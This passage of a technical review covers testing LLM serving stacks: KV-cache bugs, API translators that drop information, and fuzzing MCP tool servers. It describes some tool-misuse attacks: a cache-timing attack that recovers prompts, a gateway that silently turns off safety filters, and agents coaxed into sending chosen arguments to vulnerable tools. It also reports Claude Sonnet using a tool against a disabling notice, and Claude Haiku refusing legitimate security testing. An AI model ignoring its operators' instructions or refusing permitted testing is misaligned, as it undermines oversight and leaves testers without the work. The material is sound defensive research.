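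### Cache faults that leave no symptom

GRIEF can detect a cache fault only if the fault has a visible effect, such as a changed answer or an inconsistent cache event, and many faults have none. Cheong and colleagues searched the bug-fix histories of vLLM and SGLang and collected 29 bugs in which a request used cache memory wrongly. They compare the cache to an ordinary program's memory allocator, where most of the bugs have close counterparts.

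| Fault | What the server does | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Write to a shared block | Stores one request's new data in a block that others are reading | Everyone whose prompt has the same opening gets altered answers |
| Use after free | Gives away a block that another request or the prefix cache still needs | An answer draws on another user's text |
| Uninitialized read | Treats a block as filled when it has written nothing there | An answer draws on leftover data |
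| Wrong or stale mapping | Sends the graphics processor an outdated or incorrect block table | A request reads or overwrites the wrong data |

Standard memory checkers miss these faults because all the blocks lie inside one valid region. If request B reads C's block, the address is still legal. KVGuard, the tool that Cheong and colleagues built, therefore keeps its own record for each block. The record lists the requests that may read or write the block and the entries that the server has filled since it last assigned the block. KVGuard compares the server's behavior with this record at five points:

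1. when the server assigns, shares or frees a block;
2. when it builds the block table in main memory;
3. when it copies the table to the graphics processor;
4. when a kernel looks up a block in the table;
5. when the kernel reads or writes the data.

In the earlier example, KVGuard would raise an alarm when the server freed block 1, because B still had permission to read it. Comparing answers could reveal the fault only after C had overwritten the block.

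Cheong and colleagues tested each of the 29 bugs on the last version before its fix and on the fixed version. KVGuard reported a violation on every faulty version and on none of the fixed ones. In one run, a vLLM bug caused 276 accesses to other requests' blocks and changed 30 of 64 answers. Most of the bugs had no visible effect in these runs. In one SGLang case, the server overwrote cache data that a live request was using, yet every answer matched the fixed version's. The same fault could have produced wrong answers with a different prompt or a new kernel.

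The perfect score is limited evidence because Cheong and colleagues selected bugs of the kind KVGuard can recognize. KVGuard misses some cache faults, such as when two different prompts receive the same identifying code and share a block by mistake, or when the server applies the wrong scaling factor to compressed data. The eight new faults it found, three in vLLM and five in SGLang, are better evidence that the method is useful. One left a request waiting forever although memory was free. In another, the server released the cache data of a canceled request while a second process was still copying it.

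KVGuard caught 23 of the 37 old and new faults only at the last three points. Records of assigned and freed blocks would not have exposed those 23, so GRIEF's check on cache events would have missed them unless they also had a visible effect. Cheong and colleagues suggest using KVGuard as the oracle for a fuzzer such as GRIEF. The fuzzer would supply unusual schedules, and KVGuard would report memory misuse even when the answers looked normal.

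The slowdown from KVGuard varies a lot. With a 14-billion-parameter model, average time per output token rose by 3.0% on vLLM and 7.4% on SGLang, but with a one-billion-parameter model and long prompts, KVGuard slowed SGLang almost elevenfold. At a light load on that small model, vLLM ran at about half its normal speed with KVGuard and at less than a hundredth with NVIDIA's general-purpose memory checker. A slowdown also shifts the timing of requests, so a fault that occurs only within a very short time window might disappear when a checker is running, or a new one might appear. It makes sense to run the same traces with and without the checker.

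### Changing the server's internal state directly

A fuzzer outside the server may need a huge number of traces to reach a rare internal state. *Fracture*, a small open-source project on GitHub by botirk38, proposes changing that state directly. The program takes a snapshot of an engine's internal state, including its block tables, prefix cache and scheduler queues. It changes part of the snapshot, loads it back into the engine, runs one step, and checks whether the engine crashes or breaks one of its own rules. A tester can restore the same snapshot to reproduce a failure without recreating the timing of dozens of requests.

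This method can create states that no real traffic could produce. If a tester swaps two entries in a block table and the engine gives a wrong answer, the engine may have no bug at all, because it is only required to work with a correct table. The tester still has to find a sequence of requests that leads to that state, or at least show that one could exist. Deliberately damaged states are more useful for fault injection, which tests whether the engine's internal checks detect the damage before it reaches a user.

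According to Fracture's project page, a single line of code will find bugs immediately, but botirk38 has published no results to support this. The project supports only vLLM so far, and SGLang support is planned. Its list of known bugs could still help a tester choose what to try. In one vLLM bug, the scheduler found data in the cache and then discarded it before using it.

### Tests written by a language model

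Property-based testing, the method behind Schemathesis, can also check how a server behaves under load. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) had an AI coding agent running Claude Opus 5 write property-based tests for ten programs, including vLLM and SGLang. The agent read the programs' code and documentation, wrote and ran tests, and revised those whose failures it judged to be false alarms. For the inference engines, its tests checked that an answer does not depend on the other requests being processed, that streaming does not change the answer, and that the engine applies an adapter it has accepted.

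Naziri and colleagues filed 180 bug reports. Of these, 44 duplicated reports that other people had made too recently for the model to have seen them in training. The inference engines accounted for 36 of the duplicates, so other users and researchers were evidently finding many of the same faults at about the same time. Maintainers confirmed 65 of the 136 non-duplicate reports, including at least one in each of the ten programs, and rejected three.

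The agent's tests still need human review. Naziri and colleagues examined 30 distinct failures from all ten programs and found that only nine were real bugs. Tests of inference engines can also raise false alarms because of the batching effects that Thinking Machines Lab described. A test that requires identical text should therefore run in a deterministic mode or apply the log-probability rule.

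### Caches shared between servers

Large deployments often add an external store through which many servers share cached data, so requests can interfere with each other even if they run on different machines at different times. The store files each piece of data under a key, which it uses to determine whether two requests can use the same data. *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examined three programs that connect vLLM to such stores. It found that all three computed the key from the prompt's tokens and, at most, some general facts about the model, but did not include the adapter.

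This omission can cause a silent failure. One server computes cache data for a prompt with adapter A and stores it. Another server receives the same prompt with adapter B, finds a matching key, loads A's data and generates an answer from it with B's weights. vLLM's own local cache keeps the two adapters apart, so a test of one server would not reveal the problem.

To confirm that this happens in practice, Song and colleagues stored data from one graphics processor and requested the same tokens on another with a different configuration. An internal counter showed how many tokens the second processor loaded instead of computing. The researchers compared the second processor's answers with those from a run without the shared store. Mixing adapters lowered accuracy from 0.94 to 0.64. On SGLang, loading data saved in an incompatible number format lowered accuracy on reasoning problems from 0.94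 to zero. Sharing data between copies of a model with different weight precision changed the text of some answers but had no statistically significant effect on accuracy.

The same gap can compromise privacy. vLLM lets a customer attach a secret value, or salt, to a request so that other customers cannot reuse its cached data. The shared stores ignored the salt, so an observer on another server could submit a list of candidate prompts, time the first token of each response, and identify with 93% accuracy which prompt the victim had used. The attack cannot reconstruct a prompt that is not on the list.

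The experiments covered 12 models and more than 160 configurations, but the vLLM runs used version 0.9.2. Cheong and colleagues were testing version 0.32.0 two months later, so operators should check whether their own versions have the fault. Song and colleagues provide a method for this, in which the tester holds the prompt constant, changes one setting at a time, and looks for any setting that changes the cached data but not the key.

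A tester should also check that servers with identical settings still share data. The obvious repair, adding the adapter's number to the key, can prevent this because two servers may give the same adapter different numbers. Comparing answers would not reveal the problem, since every answer would still be correct. The only signs would be slower responses and a counter of reused tokens that stays at zero.

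## Experiments on translation between model APIs

A request can also change before it reaches an inference server. Anthropic and Google each have their own API format, and OpenAI has two, Chat Completions and the newer Responses. An agent written for Anthropic's format can run on a Gemini model only if a translator rewrites each request and converts each reply back. Developers use translators so that they can compare or switch models without rewriting the application. The translator may be a library inside the application, a proxy on the developer's machine, a shared gateway, or a compatibility endpoint that the model's vendor runs.

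Ding (2026) notes in *LLM-Rosetta* that translating directly between every pair of N formats would take N(N − 1)/2 adapters, or 45 for ten formats. LLM-Rosetta, an open-source translator in use at Argonne National Laboratory, would need only ten, because it converts each format to and from one shared representation. Ding argues that this works because the formats have the same core meaning and differ mostly in syntax. For example, Anthropic has a separate field for the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), while Chat Completions puts it in the list of messages. The role `assistant` in OpenAI's format is `model` in Google's. Because a correct translator changes many such fields, a tester who compares the original and translated requests line by line will find many differences, most of them harmless.

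Ding's main evidence that LLM-Rosetta loses nothing is a set of tests that convert a request into the shared representation and back into the same format. A field can be intact after these conversions even if another provider would never receive it, because LLM-Rosetta can set provider-specific data aside and restore it afterwards. Only 10 of the 1,364 tests convert between providers. Ding also acknowledges that tests written alongside the code may share its assumptions.

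### A tool error that becomes a result

If an agent looks up the weather while the weather service is down, Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* tells the application to return the error message with the `is_error` flag set to true. The table shows where each piece of information belongs in three formats.

| Information | Anthropic Messages | Gemini | OpenAI Chat Completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| This is a tool's result | A `tool_result` block | A `functionResponse` part | A message with the role `tool` |
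| The call it answers | `tool_use_id` | `id` (optional) | `tool_call_id` |
| The tool's name | Only in the earlier call | `name` (required) | Only in the earlier call |
| The text | `content` | `response`, under the key `output` | `content` |
| The tool failed | `is_error: true` | `response`, under the key `error` | No field |

To translate the block for Gemini, the translator copies the identifier, finds the tool's name in the earlier call, and puts the error message under `error`. If the translator uses neither `output` nor `error` as a key, Google's *Class FunctionResponse* specifies that the whole response counts as the tool's output. The request is still well formed and Gemini accepts it, but the model receives the error message as the weather tool's normal output.

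A model could probably infer a failure from a message that begins "ConnectionError". If a deployment script printed "Uploading files" and then failed, the failure would be harder to detect, because only the flag distinguishes that text from a normal result.

*Testing Conversation Preservation Across LLM APIs* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) captured this loss in requests from version 7 of the AI SDK, a toolkit from the web company Vercel. Anthropic's live API accepted the original request and Gemini's accepted the translation. Chat Completions has no error field, so a translator targeting it has fewer options: it can write the error into the text, warn the caller, or refuse the request.

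### How isloss compares two requests

Liu and colleagues built a test oracle, isloss, to find such losses without calling a model. It borrows an idea from compiler research, where a validator checks each translation against its source instead of trying to prove that the compiler is always right. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the translator with a dummy server as its destination, and record the request it sends.
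2. Convert the original and the translated request into a shared representation named ConvIR.
3. Compare the two versions using 27 fixed rules.

ConvIR describes a conversation as an ordered list of events plus the settings the caller chose. Each event has a speaker, a content type, the content and any flags. In the weather example, both versions contain a tool result with the same text and a link to the same call, but only the original has the error flag.

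Thirteen of the rules check for losses, including missing events, broken links between calls and results, changed order and altered settings. Eight identify harmless changes, such as a new role name. The other six record notes and degradations that the study counts separately, such as when a translator turns a system instruction into a user message. Unlike LLM-Rosetta's shared representation, ConvIR is not used to produce the translation.

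When a translator drops information, the loss is avoidable if the target API documents a native field for that information, and silent if the translator gives no warning. Losing the error flag is avoidable when translating to Gemini but unavoidable when translating to Chat Completions, though the translator can still disclose the loss.

Some vendors disclose losses only in their documentation. Bifrost, an open-source gateway, lists seven OpenAI parameters that it ignores when the target is Anthropic, including the random seed and log-probabilities. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* says that the company's compatibility layer ignores most unsupported fields without an error, and that the page documents them all. Google's *Using OpenAI libraries with Vertex AI* has a similar rule for its cloud platform. An application that sends an unsupported field still gets no signal that the field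 was ignored. LLM-Rosetta records a warning for each dropped feature in an internal object, which helps only if the application reads it.

### How reliable the checker is

Liu and colleagues tested isloss on cases that had not shaped its rules. They had AI agents write pairs of requests from the vendors' specifications, without access to the checker's code. Some pairs contained a planted fault and others only a permitted change. isloss found 95 of 125 faults (76%) and wrongly flagged 2 of 100 permitted changes. With four later batches included, it found 160 of 220 faults (73%) and wrongly flagged 5 of 170 permitted changes.

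The table compares isloss with other methods on the original 225 pairs. The score J is the share of faults found minus the share of permitted changes flagged, so a perfect method scores 1. A reference is a translation known to be correct.

| Method | Needs a reference | Faults found, of 125 | Permitted changes flagged, of 100 | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| isloss | No | 95 | 2 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | No | 103 | 12 | 0.70 |
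| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 105 | 32 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | No | 72 | 6 | 0.52 |
| Text comparison (diff) after normalization | Yes | 124 | 15 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Yes | 120 | 12 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Yes | 108 | 6 | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 122 | 25 | 0.73 |

When a correct translation is available as a reference, a simple diff does better than isloss. The comparison without references matters more, because a tester who already had a correct translation of every request would hardly need to test the translator. In that comparison, isloss has the highest score, but its 95% confidence interval (0.66 to 0.82) overlaps heavily with that of Gemini 3.8 Flash (0.61 to 0.79). Its clearer advantages are that it raises fewer false alarms, gives the same verdict every time it checks the same translation, and costs nothing per request.

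A schema check cannot reliably detect a lost message, because a conversation with one message deleted is usually still valid. Translating a request back into its original format could reveal the loss, but this requires a translator that works in both directions, and 10 of the 14 routes in the main study had none.

Liu and colleagues grouped findings with the same cause into 54 candidate defects, and two people judged each one. The reviewers confirmed 31, accepted 11 as legitimate changes and disagreed on 12. Of the 28 candidates involving avoidable losses, they confirmed 23, accepted one and disagreed on four. They confirmed unavoidable losses as defects much less often, in only 6 of the 16 cases on which they agreed. When two pairs of reviewers judged the same sample, their verdicts differed by 37.5 percentage points on unavoidable losses but by only about 6 on avoidable ones. This supports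 using avoidable losses for the headline figures.

To check coverage, the team collected 125 public reports of translation bugs from 12 issue trackers. The rules cover 99 of them. Most of the others involve things ConvIR does not represent, such as transport timing or the translator rejecting a valid request. About 35% of the request bugs were silent, compared with 62% to 67% of the reply bugs, so replies need at least as much testing as requests. The corpus has the usual reporting bias, and much of it comes from LiteLLM.

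### Losses in constructed requests

The main experiment covered five open-source translator projects: LiteLLM, LLM-Rosetta, the AI SDK (versions 5 and 7), and two proxies for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, `@musistudio/llms` and `claude-code-proxy`. Together they offered 14 routes from Anthropic's format to another format or back to Anthropic's own.

Liu and colleagues listed 14 request features, such as failed tools, forced tool use and hidden reasoning, and generated requests that together cover every combination of values for any four features. Of the 357 distinct requests, 51 satisfied Anthropic's documented rules. Sending these 51 through 14 routes made 714 attempts, of which the translators completed 685 and refused 29.

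Of the 685 completed translations, 467 contained at least one undisclosed change that the rules treat as a potential defect. In 333 of these, the translated request also passed an offline check of the target's format. The headline count includes only the 127 translations (18.5% of the 685) in which at least one silent, avoidable change affected the prompt, a role or tool information. Other ways of counting gave between 12.9% and 25.7%.

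All 127 qualifying changes came from three of the five projects. `@musistudio/llms` had 44 in 153 translations, each version of the AI SDK had 39 in 153, and `claude-code-proxy` had 5 in 22. Counting the two nearly identical AI SDK versions once lowers the overall rate to 16.5%. LLM-Rosetta had none, although 120 of its 153 translations contained some potential defect. LiteLLM also had none, but only because the researchers recorded its output just before the conversion to final text, when it still contained fields that failed the format check. The final text contained five qualifying changes, which would bring the total to 132.

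Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted only 13 of the 51 requests, mainly because the others contained placeholder reasoning data or set two sampling controls together. For the 13 accepted requests, the rate was 18.7% (34 of 182), so the rejected requests do not explain the headline figure.

The gateways Bifrost and new-api also made potentially harmful changes to requests in 187 of 204 translations, by the broad count that includes unavoidable losses. A third gateway, Portkey, refused every request in Anthropic's format that was bound for OpenAI or Gemini. This made the service unavailable for those requests but did not alter their meaning.

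### Why recorded requests gave a lower rate

Liu and colleagues also captured 36 requests from six command-line coding agents. These included 14 distinct requests in Anthropic's format, seven of which passed the check against that format's rules. Sending those seven through the 14 routes gave 98 tests, of which 4 (4.1%) met the headline criteria. Sending all 14 requests gave 196 tests, of which 13 (6.6%) met the criteria.

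The gap probably comes mainly from how the synthetic requests were built. Each contains many features that a translator can mishandle, while a typical agent request uses few of them. For example, a translator that always drops the error flag does no harm to a conversation in which no tool has failed. The denominators also differ, because the recorded figures include refused translations. Without refusals, 13 of 196 becomes 13 of 147, or 8.8%. Seven requests are too small a sample for 4.1% to be an estimate of the production rate, and 18.5% isn't one either.

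A low rate per request can still affect many sessions. An agent usually resends the whole conversation at each step, so one failed tool call remains in every later request. In 9 of 12 complete agent sessions, isloss found at least one undisclosed change of meaning, using a broader standard than the headline criteria.

The recorded requests also exposed faults that the synthetic set could not. When the researchers replayed requests from Google's command-line agent through another gateway, CLIProxyAPI, the gateway removed the system prompt in all four cases and turned off Gemini's safety filters without logging the change. The application's log would still have shown the system prompt it sent, so an investigator would need the gateway's outgoing request to find out what had happened.

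### Replies and streams

A translator also has to convert the model's reply, which most agents receive as a stream. Anthropic marks the start and end of each block of text, while OpenAI Chat sends the reply in small pieces without such marks. Ding reports that Gemini can signal the end of a reply before sending the last piece of text.

Liu and colleagues tested streams with a metamorphic relation they call stream equivalence. They fixed the content of a reply to keep variation in the model's output out of the comparison, gave it to the translator once as a whole and once as a stream, and joined the pieces of the translated stream. The two translations should contain the same message.

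They then fed 558 translated streams from seven translators to OpenAI's official client libraries for Python and Node. At least one library failed on 203 of them (36.4%), raising an exception or assembling a corrupted message without an error. Translators could have avoided 199 of these failures. Failures per translator ranged from 17 of 80 streams for Bifrost to 58 of 80 for the one-api gateway.

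In 60 cases, both libraries built a corrupted message without raising an exception. In another 75, only one library raised an exception, and the other built a corrupted message. A tester should therefore run both, since a fault that raises an exception in one programming language can go unreported in another. These streams came from constructed replies, so the 36.4% figure is not an estimate of how often real streams fail.

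Three of the seven translators mishandled the field that gives the reason a reply ended. Gemini reports a normal stop even when the model has called a tool, whereas OpenAI's format has a separate value, `tool_calls`, for that case. These translators returned "stop" instead, so an agent that uses the field to decide whether to run a tool could end its work early. The numbering error that merged two tool calls in LiteLLM is a related fault.

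### Effects on the model's behavior

A change in a request matters only if it changes what the model does. Liu and colleagues tested ten kinds of information loss on prompts whose correct answer depended on the lost information, and nine of the ten kinds changed at least one outcome.

Two Gemini models behaved as intended in 30 of 30 trials with the error flag and in none without it. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, fell from 25 of 60 to none when the flag was removed. The size of the effect depends on the prompt. In a separate test with one prompt and no sampling randomness, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the intended response in ten of ten trials both with and without the flag. When a model had to say which of several parallel calls had produced which result, dropping the identifiers that link results to calls also reduced success from 30 of 30 to zero.

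Another experiment concerned an instruction that arrives partway through a conversation. An agent lists some files with a tool named `run_cmd`. Its harness then inserts a system message that disables the tool, and the user asks the agent to delete a file. The researchers wrote 11 versions of the message and tried each in two positions. Every translator treated all 22 requests the same way:

| Translator | What happened to the instruction |
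|---|---|
| AI SDK v5, LLM-Rosetta | Kept, with its role and position |
| AI SDK v7, `claude-code-proxy` | The translator refused the request with an error |
| LiteLLM | Became a user message with an added note |
| `@musistudio/llms` | Disappeared without a warning |

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite refused to use the tool in all 11 trials for each position when the instruction was present, and in none after the deletion. With LiteLLM's version, models still refused in five of the six combinations of model and position, but Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped refusing when the instruction came last. Models learn to give system messages more weight than user messages, so a translation can weaken an instruction even if it keeps the wording.

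A related test on two Claude models removed a similar notice from inside a user message. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused in all 30 trials with the notice and in none without it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in only 10 of 30 trials with the notice and in none without it, a drop that was not statistically significant. In nine of the trials where Sonnet used the tool despite the notice, it wrote that an instruction in the chat could not disable a tool.

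The researchers also gave Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 100 school math questions from the GSM8K dataset, using both original and translated requests. Translation caused no detectable drop in accuracy, which was 0 to 3 percentage points higher with the translated requests. This is expected because a math question in a single message contains no failed tool calls or mid-conversation instructions for a translator to lose. A team that used GSM8K to approve a translator for agents would therefore learn little about the faults described here.

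The researchers' own test program had a similar bug. It did not pass the output limit and some other settings to the AI SDK, so isloss reported that the SDK had lost them. After the researchers corrected the program, the number of AI SDK translations with a potential defect fell from 240 of 306 to 194, and they withdrew one of the GSM8K comparisons. Testers should capture the translator's input as well as its output, so that they don't attribute their own omissions to the translator.

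### What translators can and cannot preserve

Of the 54 candidate defects, 23 involved information that the target format had no native way to represent. Chat Completions cannot carry the signed reasoning blocks that Anthropic uses, and Gemini rejects a system message in the middle of a conversation. Tool names can have up to 128 characters in Anthropic's format but only 64 in OpenAI's, so a translator has to shorten long names and restore them in the reply.

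The disagreement over silent repair applies here too. Ding chose to ignore unsupported fields and record a warning, while Liu and colleagues want translators to refuse or warn explicitly when the target API cannot represent the information. The two positions are close if the warning reaches the caller.

Some losses look deliberate, or at least known to the developers. In the four best-tested projects, Liu and colleagues found 41 classes of request changes, and existing unit tests treated the changed output as correct for 26 of them. For instance, LiteLLM's tests pass only if the system instruction becomes a user message. A developer may have chosen such behavior deliberately, or may have copied the program's output into the test. Either way, repairing the translation will make the tests fail, and a maintainer may then conclude that the repair is wrong.

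Liu and colleagues identified 17 mappings that vendors' documents leave open or describe inconsistently, such as whether a tool result may be empty and where to put one provider's reasoning signature in another provider's format. One Anthropic page described system messages in the middle of a conversation, but according to the API reference, no system role existed. Tests against the live Gemini API resolved 13 of the 17. For open cases, isloss counts a loss only if there is evidence that the target can carry the information.

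A published mapping makes testing easier because a tester can turn each row into a test, including the rows that document losses. For example, LiteLLM's *v1/messages → /responses Parameter Mapping* states that `max_tokens` becomes `max_output_tokens` and that the translator ignores any part of a system prompt that isn't text. Undocumented assumptions are harder to find. According to LLM-Rosetta's *Provider & CLI Compatibility Matrix*, an early version of the translator looked for image data under `inline_data`, but Google's command-line agent sent it under `inlineData`. The translator dropped the image and produced a warning and an empty message.

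Developers can sometimes avoid translation altogether. LiteLLM's *native passthrough* describes an option that forwards requests in Anthropic's format unchanged to hosts that accept them.

### Testing a translator from the outside

isloss needs to see the translated request, which is impossible when a vendor translates on its own servers. For Google's OpenAI-compatible Gemini endpoint, Liu and colleagues therefore wrote distinguishing conversations, in which the model's answer depends on one particular field. A good conversation of this kind gives the expected answer in at least nine of ten trials when the field is intact and in at most three when it is missing. They ran each one through the compatible endpoint and through Gemini's native API.

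The endpoint passed 10 of 11 such probes. In the other, it appeared to keep only the last of two system messages at the start of a conversation. An application that puts its safety rules in one message and its formatting rules in the next could lose the safety rules.

Other tests found differences that could cause problems for a client written for OpenAI. The endpoint counted the model's hidden reasoning toward the output limit, and reasoning made up 98% of the output tokens in 45 calls, so a limit that seems high can leave little room for the answer. The endpoint also rejected all five requests that returned a tool's result without the thought signature, a piece of data that Gemini attaches to its reasoning and that the client must send back. Google's *OpenAI compatibility* says that the endpoint supports these signatures, but a client that discards unfamiliar fields will fail on its second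 request.

### What maintainers fixed

Liu and colleagues opened 26 issue reports in October 2026. By October 15, maintainers had fixed seven, and the researchers had confirmed each fix by rerunning the tests. One more was partly fixed, one was closed without a reply, and 17 were still open. The open reports are weak evidence about whether maintainers accept the findings, because maintainers had had at most two weeks to respond.

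These behaviors tend to persist unless someone fixes them. In each of 50 consecutive LiteLLM releases, the translation to OpenAI's format changed the meaning of at least 31 of the 51 test requests. But a translator can sometimes avoid a loss that the target format seems to make inevitable. Newer versions of the AI SDK's OpenAI package preserve the tool-error flag in all 57 test cases that contain one, even though Chat Completions has no field for it.

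## Experiments on tool servers and the agents that call them

Even when a model's reply reaches the harness intact, the MCP server may mishandle the arguments of a tool call it contains, and the agent may mishandle the result.

### An MCP exchange and what testers can fuzz

An MCP server and its host exchange messages in JSON-RPC, a JSON format in which each request carries a number and the reply repeats it. Until July 2026, an exchange had four steps:

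1. The host sends an initialize request with its protocol version and the features it supports, and the server answers with its own.
2. The host asks for the list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description for the model to read, and a schema for the arguments.
3. The model chooses a tool and writes the arguments, and the host sends the call. The call might name a tool `search` and set its argument `q` to "otters".
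4. The server runs the tool and returns a result or an error.

A request that breaks the protocol gets a JSON-RPC error, but a tool that runs and fails returns an ordinary result with an error flag, so the model can read the message and try something else.

| Step | What a tester can vary | Valid behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Initialize | An unknown protocol version, or a tool call sent before the handshake ends | An error that names the problem |
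| List tools | The same request many times, or during another call | A complete list each time |
| Call a tool | Missing, extra or out-of-range arguments, or a tool that does not exist | A quick, specific rejection with no side effects |
| Cancel a call | A cancellation before, during or after the work, or for a call that never existed | The work stops or finishes once, and the server keeps answering |
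| Return a result | A huge result, broken JSON, a reply with another call's number, or no reply | The host treats the call as failed and keeps running |

The last row tests the host, so the tester replaces the real server with a dummy that sends bad results.

The July 28, 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol removed the handshake and the session. Every request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities, according to the list of changes (Model Context Protocol, 2026). To keep state between calls, a server issues a handle, an identifier that the client passes back as an ordinary tool argument. Testers of the new version can therefore skip the handshake but should try handles that have expired, were never issued, or belong to another client.

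The new format also adds a target for testing. In an example on the Model Context Protocol blog, the tool's name appears in both an HTTP header and the request body, so a tester can put a different name in each. If a gateway checks permissions using the header but the server runs the tool named in the body, a forbidden call could get through. The server should therefore reject requests in which the two names don't match.

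### Fuzzers that work from tool schemas

MCP Server Fuzzer, an open-source command-line program, retrieves a server's list of tools and generates arguments for them using Hypothesis, a Python library for property-based testing. It sends realistic data in one phase and malicious data in another, and can also fuzz the protocol messages. Because the server carries out the calls, the fuzzer has a safety system that confines file operations and stops the server from opening browsers and other applications.

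MCP Server Fuzzer's *MCP Server Fuzz Results & Fuzzer Testing Guide* gives the project's own results for three servers, with at most five runs per tool:

| Server | Tools tested | Runs | Exceptions | "Success rate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome DevTools MCP | 26 | 130 | 13 | 90.0% |
| DesktopCommanderMCP | 23 | 115 | 4 | 96.5% |
| MCP Server Chart | 14 | 50 | 49 | 2.0% |

A run counts as a success if it raises no exception, even when the server should have refused an invalid input. The screenshot tool in Chrome DevTools MCP accepts three image formats and correctly rejected "unknown_value", but the fuzzer listed the tool among its "vulnerabilities". The chart server scored 2% largely because it checks its inputs strictly, while a server that accepted anything would score 100%. The count may also hide real faults. Some chart tools ran past a 60-second limit, and some malformed inputs caused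 errors in the drawing code, which suggests those inputs had passed the earlier checks.

The tables total 295 runs with a pooled success rate of 78%, but the summary on the same page lists more than 650 runs and an average above 90%. A more useful report would count valid and invalid inputs separately.

MCPLint combines a fuzzer with 56 fixed validation rules. Of these rules, fifteen cover the protocol, three cover the order of calls, and ten cover edge cases such as null bytes, deep nesting and timeouts. MCPLint can also record a server's tool definitions and report when a later version changes them in a way that would break clients. Its documentation describes coverage-guided fuzzing that runs for five minutes by default, but gives no results.

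### Arguments that fit the schema but break the description

A tool's schema may define an argument only as text, while the tool's description limits it to paths inside the user's workspace. A path to a file outside the workspace still fits the schema. If the tool reads that file and returns normally, a test that checks only for crashes will miss the violation.

Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026), in *ToFu*, used these descriptions to build test oracles. For each tool, their fuzzer works as follows:

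1. A language model reads the description and selects the relevant checks from a fixed set of 74. It also writes the first test inputs.
2. A coverage-guided fuzzer mutates the inputs for 60 seconds, keeping them valid under the schema.
3. In Python servers, hooks record which files the tool opens, which commands it runs and which addresses it contacts. For other servers, ToFu relies mainly on whether the tool accepts an input that a check classifies as hostile.

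The model does not judge the results. Ananto and colleagues ran ToFu on 273 open-source servers and got 508 candidate bugs. They manually rejected 103 as harmless and removed 152 duplicates, leaving 253 bugs in 118 servers. Of these, 64 let a caller reach files outside the permitted folder, and three let a caller run operating-system commands. Another 173 involved tools that copied hostile text unchanged into their output or logs. The harm this does depends on which program reads the text next.

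The sample includes only the 273 servers that installed without trouble and completed at least one call without an outside account, so 118 of 273 is not an estimate of the rate among all MCP servers. A short run also finds only some of the faults. Three repetitions each found about 430 candidates, but only 342 appeared in all three.

During the tests, one server deleted files outside its workspace and another closed terminal sessions it had not opened. DesktopCommanderMCP, which had the highest success rate in MCP Server Fuzzer's table, started processes without limit.

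Checks need to be chosen to suit each tool. When Ananto and colleagues instead ran all 74 checks on every tool, the number of reports more than doubled, and over 90% of the reports on newly flagged tools were false. A shell command is hostile input when a tool expects a file name, but normal input for a tool meant to run shell commands.

### From a risky path in the code to a request that reaches it

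ToFu sends arguments straight to the tool. In practice, a model writes them, so a fault may be hard to reach through an agent. Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VIPER-MCP*, looked for faults that an ordinary conversation can trigger:

1. Static analysis, which examines source code without running it, traces each tool argument through the server. It reports a path if the argument can reach a function that runs a shell command, fetches a web address or opens a file, with no safety check on the way.
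2. Further queries identify the tool that contains the path.
3. A language model writes four requests in different styles that should lead an agent to call this tool with a test value.
4. An agent handles the requests, and hooks in the server record whether the value reaches the dangerous function.
5. A model scores each request from 0 to 10 for choosing the right tool and from 0 to 10 for how far the value got. VIPER-MCP then rewrites a high-scoring request and tries again. It changes the wording if the agent chose the wrong tool, and the value if the value stopped short.

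Sun and colleagues scanned 39,884 repositories and confirmed 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities, 67 of which had CVE identifiers at publication. They counted a finding only if the agent's call had an observable effect.

To measure errors, they ran VIPER-MCP and two other scanners on 130 servers with known vulnerabilities and 130 that two security experts had judged safe:

| Scanner | Safe servers flagged, of 130 | Vulnerable servers missed, of 130 |
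|---|---|---|
| VIPER-MCP | 0 | 10 |
| Cisco's MCP scanner | 32 | 95 |
| MCPSafetyScanner | 56 | 83 |

The comparison favors VIPER-MCP because it had discovered the faults in 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers. If all ten misses were among the other 63, it missed 16% of the faults that other people had found. The misses were types of fault it does not look for, such as database injection.

The agent often hid the fault by tidying up the arguments. In one case, it replaced the test value, an odd project identifier inside a web address, with an ordinary number. The test value reached the file system only in the fourth round, so a single test through an agent could have missed the vulnerability. Ananto and colleagues argue that a server should not depend on this tidying, since an attacker may be able to get around it. In all six agent frameworks they tried, they could send chosen arguments to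 a tool just by asking the agent to repeat some text.

A model used as a tester can refuse to do the testing. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote and scored the requests, VIPER-MCP triggered faults in at most two of the 130 vulnerable servers because the model refused. With GPT-5.4-mini, it triggered faults in 83 to 88.

### How far scanners agree

Chen, An and colleagues (2026) collected 64,611 distinct MCP servers for *Rethinking MCP Security* and got more than 37,000 of them running so they could be tested. Existing scanners flagged 96.89% of servers as risky, which gives an operator little help in choosing between them. The researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand and found that fewer than half were correct. They also found clear inconsistencies between scanners.

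Ananto and colleagues ran ToFu and five other analyzers on the same 273 servers, and their results show how large such disagreements can be. ToFu flagged 118 of the servers. The last column gives the expected overlap if each analyzer had flagged the same number of servers independently of ToFu.

| Analyzer | What it examines | Servers flagged | Also flagged by ToFu | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
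| Claude Sonnet 5 | Each tool, in a single review | 119 | 71 | 51 |
| CodeQL | Source code, with general security queries | 95 | 56 | 41 |
| ToolFuzz | An agent's attempts to use the tool | 92 | 56 | 40 |
| VIPER-MCP, static stage | Paths from arguments to dangerous functions | 48 | 36 | 21 |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | Tool descriptions, and code compared with its documentation | 46 | 23 | 20 |

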